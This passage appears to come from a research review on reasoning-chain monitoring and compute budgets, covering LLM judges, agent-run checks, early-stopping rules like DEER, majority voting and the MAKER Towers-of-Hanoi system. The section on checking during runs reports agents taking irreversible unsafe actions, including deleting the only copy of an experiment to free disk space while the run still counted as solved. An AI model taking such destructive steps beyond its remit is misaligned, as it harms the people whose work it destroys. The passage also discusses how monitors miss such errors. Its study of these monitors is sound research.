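The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning. The stronger ones were more selective, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected nearly half of the right answers, perhaps because it found faults in reasoning that had still led to the right result. Even the strong judges accepted more answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning, and Tu and colleagues suspect that its wrong chains were unusually convincing. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first, so these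 results may understate what a careful monitor can do.

Position also affected the judges. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into each chain. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with the original chains, 39.2% with the statements at the end and 18.4% with them at the start. If real errors have the same effect, judges will be less likely to catch late errors than early ones. But the inserted statements were not errors, and a judge may be more likely to reject any chain that begins strangely.

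The instructions given to a monitor can matter as much as the text it sees. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of runs with faults that left the reply unchanged. It could not tell these runs from the corresponding clean ones, which looked identical to it and which it flagged just as often. When shown every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It did less well when it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply. The perfect score is unlikely to carry over to most real work, which is far more complex than a simulated support desk, but asking about each step takes little extra effort.

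### Easy and hard tasks

Jia and Mu point out a problem for any monitor that reads chains. On easy tasks, a model often reaches the right answer despite an error in its chain, so flagging the error is a false alarm, and even a chain without errors may not show how the model reached its answer. On hard tasks, the answer depends on the chain, but the model tends to build on a wrong step until it finishes. Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring is most necessary on hard tasks, where there is the least time to intervene.

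The difference between tasks is well supported and much larger than the difference between early and late errors. If wrong answers are equally harmful on every task, s(k) alone makes an error on a hard puzzle about ten times as important as one in school arithmetic. Choosing which chains to read may therefore matter more than choosing which steps to read.

The point about timing is less certain, because Jia and Mu did not test a monitor or measure how quickly a model commits to an error. If a chain only produces an answer, someone can read the chain afterwards and reject the answer before using it. Catching errors quickly matters more when the model takes actions during the chain, or when finishing a chain that will fail would use a lot of compute.

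### Checking during the run

Catching an error during a run can keep later steps from building on it. An outside check seems necessary, because Rahman and colleagues found that agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing had visibly broken.

However, frequent checks produce more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of correct steps would interrupt 63% of correct 100-step runs at least once. It would also flag some errors that the agent was about to fix. In 50 failed runs that Qi and colleagues examined closely, the agents later repaired 62% of the errors that were not decisive. It may therefore be better to wait a few steps before intervening, unless the next action is hard to undo.

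Waiting to check a chain is riskier for a monitor that relies on the model's own uncertainty. The uncertainty signal was weaker for false claims that followed another false claim, and models grew more confident in wrong answers as their chains went on.

To detect drift, a monitor can compare each action with the original instructions. Conflicts with the instructions accounted for 52% of the decisive errors in Qi and colleagues' customer-service and similar runs and 73% in their programming runs. The first stage of their detection method gives a model the instructions and the current step in full, with summaries of earlier steps. To report an error, the model must quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. The complete method found the decisive error in 24.4% of the 120-step runs, compared with 17.4% for the best model with an ordinary prompt. They tested the method on finished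 runs, but the first stage could also work during a run because it uses only the text up to the current step.

A monitor should check irreversible actions wherever they occur. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the run still counted as solved. Of the 65 unsafe actions they found, 75% were irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed resources to keep going. A search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a monitor has to read enough of the run to know what a command will destroy.

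## What the evidence implies for budgets, stopping and restarting

A budget of 100,000 tokens allows one very long chain, ten shorter attempts at the same question, or a chain with regular checks. The best choice depends on why chains fail. Several attempts help if failures are partly due to chance, and checks help if they catch a mistake before the model has built much on it. Stopping early saves tokens if the last part of a chain rarely changes the answer.

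### Stopping when the answer seems settled

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced a stopping rule called DEER. Whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software replaces it with a prompt for the final answer. The model then writes a provisional answer, and the software averages the probability of the most likely token at each position in that answer. If the average exceeds a threshold, the software ends the thinking and the model writes its reply. Otherwise the software deletes the provisional answer and the model continues reasoning.

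DEER, the method from *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, shortened chains by about 30% to 43% and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points with four DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. In the paper's 2026 version, which covers 11 models and 10 tests, DEER shortened chains by 19% to 80% and raised accuracy by 0.3% to 5.0%.

DEER's gain in accuracy is doubtful, because the uninterrupted chains in the 2025 version did unusually badly. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 56.7% of the AIME 2024 problems without DEER and 63.3% with it. Hassid and colleagues measured 71.8% for ordinary chains from the same model. Their chains averaged about 9,600 tokens, compared with 5,800 in the DEER experiment. They left out unfinished chains, which raises their figure. But a tight token limit in the DEER experiment could explain both the short chains and the low score. If so, DEER helped partly by finishing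 before the limit.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten stopping methods on identical chains of up to 32,768 tokens and counted the tokens used for provisional answers. The DEER method lowered the accuracy of all five models on mathematics and science questions.

| Model | No reasoning | Stopped by DEER | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.7% | 57.3% | 60.4% |
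| gpt-oss-20b | 38.1% | 77.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46.9% | 68.6% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.3% | 74.0% | 82.1% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 72.7% | 76.6% |

No method did best throughout, and the one that best preserved accuracy saved few tokens. Most methods were less efficient on programming tasks. One reason is that a program usually begins with imports and function declarations, so the model's confidence in the first 20 tokens is a poor predictor of whether the program works.

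Some methods train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the model has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe kept 97% of the accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with 68% fewer tokens. Models can answer many of these questions from memory, so the savings may not carry over to harder ones. A probe in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) kept 98% of the accuracy with 26% fewer tokens. On logic puzzles it had not been trained for, it lowered accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of tokens. Few stopping rules limit the risk of such losses in advance. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) lists one method, Conformal Thinking, that has a statistical bound on the risk, but DEER has none.

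Even perfect stopping may add little accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare the chance a that the provisional answer at a point in the chain is right with the chance b that the final answer will be right if the model continues from there. Stopping at that point changes expected accuracy by a − b. To estimate this difference, they let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue four times from each of 379 points at which its provisional answer was right. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points the model kept the right answer in all four continuations.

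When Zhou and colleagues used the answer key to stop each chain at its best checkpoint, accuracy rose by 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a larger one. Each gain represents two more correct chains. Caldarella and colleagues got much larger gains from a similar rule, which gave lucky guesses many more chances to count. Stopping early is therefore mainly useful for saving tokens, and stopping at the best checkpoint saved 39% of them.

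#### Models that go on reasoning

Stopping may also save fewer tokens than intended. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that after the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, models sometimes resume reasoning in what should be the answer, often with words such as "Wait", until they write the end marker again. With DEER, this happened in 1.3% of answers from Qwen3-14B and 33.9% of answers from QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MATH-500, it never happened when the model ended its thinking by itself, but happened about 40% of the time when DEER removed at least nine tenths of the reasoning.

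Koh and colleagues suppressed most of the resumed reasoning by making the model attend more strongly to the inserted marker. Among the 178 affected answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the number of correct answers fell from 155 to 135. Accuracy rose slightly among the unaffected answers, so the intervention was not harmful in general. Most likely the resumed reasoning was useful, and some of the accuracy that DEER appears to preserve comes from reasoning it was supposed to remove.

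### Voting among several chains

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times and the software picks the most common answer. Hassid and colleagues found that shorter attempts at a question are more often right, and they use this to reduce the computation that voting needs. They start k chains at once, stop the rest when the first m have finished, and vote among those m. If there is a tie, the shortest chain wins.

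With m = 3, this method beat ordinary voting at every token budget on the mathematics tests and took up to 33% less time. With m = 1, it did well on small budgets. Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B reached 57% accuracy with about 60% of the tokens that ordinary voting needed. But with more chains, ordinary voting did better than the m = 1 version in three of the four models.

The method uses fewer tokens than ordinary voting but still far more than a single chain. The shortest of 20 chains from the Nemotron model averaged 7,083 tokens, and a random one averaged 12,270. Running all 20 until the first finishes therefore takes about 142,000 tokens. That is 42% less than the 245,000 needed to finish them all, as ordinary voting requires, but more than 11 times as many as one chain uses.

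#### Answers that survive a second attempt

Some chains should count more than others when the model's final answer is chosen by vote. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after 75% of its tokens and have the model write the rest again. If the model reaches the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. If the answer changes, both answers get a smaller vote. Writing the second ending adds roughly a quarter to the number of tokens generated for each chain.

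Five reasoning models answered problems from three mathematics competitions and a set of science problems. Right answers reappeared 45% to 96% of the time and wrong ones 14% to 62%, with the rate higher for right answers in all 20 combinations of model and test. In many wrong chains, the answer was therefore not yet settled three quarters of the way through.

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a chain reaches the right one with probability q. Right answers reappear with probability c and wrong ones with probability w. A chain whose answer changes supports both answers equally, so it doesn't affect the result. With enough chains, the right answer wins if qc > (1 − q)w, which means

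q > w/(c + w).

For gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, c was 66.0% and w was 22.3%, so the right answer would win if just over 25% of chains reached it. Ordinary voting would need more than 50%. For Nemotron2-9B, c was 45.0% and w was 37.5%, which lowers the threshold only to about 45%.

Across the 20 combinations, the method typically matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens, and with up to 21 times fewer. Its advantage could be smaller on yes/no questions, because wrong chains are more likely to agree when there is only one wrong answer than when there are many, as in a mathematics problem.

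#### Errors that all the chains share

Voting depends on chains making different mistakes. If nine chains are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes on the same questions, the majority is right only 60% of the time, so eight of the chains add nothing.

Long inputs seem to make a model repeat the same mistakes across attempts. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, Byerly and Khashabi (2026) tested eight models on seven sets of tasks, with inputs averaging between 3,600 and 18,400 words. Combining eight answers gave a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of the 56 model-task pairs. In a separate test, smaller models had to find the one document among 30 that answered a question. When that document came at the end, all eight attempts missed it in nearly 60% of cases.

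Some of the disappointing results may have other causes. On six of the seven sets, GPT-4o picked the best answer instead of counting votes. Byerly and Khashabi also sampled the eight answers with more randomness than the single answer used for comparison, which could have made the eight worse. The shared failures to find the document are better evidence, but they come from long inputs. The successes of Hassid et al. and Iwase et al. suggest that voting still works when only the reasoning is long.

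### Dropping weak starts

Voting takes fewer tokens if the software abandons unpromising chains early. Liao and colleagues generate the first 512 tokens of 64 chains, score each start with a reward model, continue only the best 16, and take the majority vote among those as the final answer. In four reasoning models, this took 28% to 29% of the tokens needed to finish all 64 chains, and average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 percentage points.

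Most of the token savings come from finishing fewer chains. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024, the 64 full chains used 781,000 tokens per question. Sixteen of them would use about 195,000, and the 48 abandoned starts added 25,000. Voting among 16 randomly chosen chains would avoid those extra tokens and use 25% of the original total. The reward model is therefore worthwhile only if the 16 chains it selects are more accurate than a random 16.

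Liao and colleagues found that a reward model ten times as large made little difference. Starts of 256 tokens gave worse results than longer ones, probably because they contained too little reasoning to judge. This limits how early the software can drop a chain. The software may also discard good chains, since a chain that starts slowly can still reach the right answer.

### Checking a long task in parts

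Dividing a task lets the model repeat only the part that went wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each is right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. A single run then succeeds 37% of the time. If a perfect checker reads each finished run and the model starts again after every failure, it needs 2.7 runs on average, or 273 steps. If the checker instead checks the work after every ten steps, each segment passes 90.4% of the time, and the task takes 100/0.904 = 111 steps on average.

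Checks also cost something. If a check costs as much as c steps and the checker reads segments of m steps, the expected total is

100 × (1 + c/m) / 0.99^m.

| Steps between checks | Free checks | Check costs 1 step | Check costs 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 202 | 606 |
| 10 | 111 | 122 | 166 |
| 20 | 122 | 128 | 153 |
| 50 | 165 | 169 | 182 |
| 100 | 273 | 276 | 287 |

The best distance between checks is roughly √(c/p) steps, where p is the error rate. With c = 1, that is 10 steps at an error rate of 1% and about 5 at 4%. An error rate that rises late in a run is therefore a reason to check more often towards the end.

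Reliability depends heavily on the checker's accuracy. If the checker misses 20% of bad segments, 97.9% of the segments it accepts are right, but all ten are right only 81% of the time. If it instead checks whole runs and misses 20% of the bad ones, only 74% of the runs it accepts are right, and getting an accepted run takes 203 steps.

False alarms also make the task longer. Going by Rahman and colleagues' figures, GPT-5.5 misses 18% of failed programming runs and wrongly flags 55% of correct ones. If it made mistakes at the same rates when checking ten-step segments, the task would take 236 steps and the result would be right 66% of the time. Running a program to test a segment is therefore a much better check than having a model just read it, provided the tests cover what matters.

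The calculation also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. METR found that GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon. Restarting is no use on tasks like those, even with a perfect checker. A budget therefore needs a limit on retries, after which the model tries another method or gets help.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can replace a checker if each part of a task is small enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Towers of Hanoi with a system called MAKER. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

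Each call to the model, GPT-4.1-mini, covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The system repeats the call until one response has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes agree. If a single vote is right with probability p, the chosen move is then right with probability

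1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each move is correct with probability p = 99.9%, a run without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million moves, which gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle. A lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a billion and raises the chance of completion to 99.9%. MAKER used a lead of three (k = 3) and completed the puzzle without an error.

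The cost of voting depends heavily on how many moves each vote covers. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that, for a given k, it grows in proportion to 1/p^(m−1), where m is the number of moves per vote. If p is 99%, voting on 100 moves at a time costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on 1,000 at a time costs about 23,000 times as much, because so few of the long segments are entirely correct.

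MAKER also discards responses with formatting errors or more than 750 tokens. In the experiment, the error rate jumped to about 10% once responses passed roughly 700 tokens. Formatting errors often accompanied confused reasoning. Discarding these responses reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, although one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known in advance, and the moves are all about equally hard. A few lines describe the position completely, so each call can start without earlier mistakes in its context. Each step has only one right move, so the software can count identical responses. The errors were also mostly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both.

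A programming project has few of these properties. Someone has to work out the plan, the steps vary in difficulty, and two good solutions may look completely different. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version of their method that also works out how to split up the task, but they leave open which tasks are hard to split.

### When a longer chain is the better purchase

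Continuing a chain is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the same tokens would elsewhere. In Zhou and colleagues' terms, b − a must exceed the value of the tokens needed to finish. The accuracy of unfinished chains is a poor guide to whether continuing is worthwhile. Among DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's unfinished chains, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens because chains with right answers tended to finish and leave the group. The chains that continued improved by 20.0 points over the same stretch.

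A model can also recover from a wrong provisional answer. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction at 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had the right answer. After the insertion, 32.2% of provisional answers were right, but 93.6% of the chains reached the right answer when the model continued. Letting a model repair a mistake can take less computation than restarting it, since in most of von Recum and colleagues' tests a wrong step lengthened the chain by less than a third.

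Longer chains also make sense for questions that short ones rarely solve. If 10% of short chains find the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, adding more votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. One longer chain that succeeds 40% of the time is then more accurate than a vote among any number of short ones.

Some work is hard to divide or compare. Majority voting needs answers that software can match, and essays and large programs are difficult to match. Restarting from a checkpoint needs a record of everything the later steps depend on, and Pai and Xian's MD5 runs succeeded much less often without the model's earlier reasoning. Unless the model can reliably summarize what it needs, a single chain that keeps its full history is safer.
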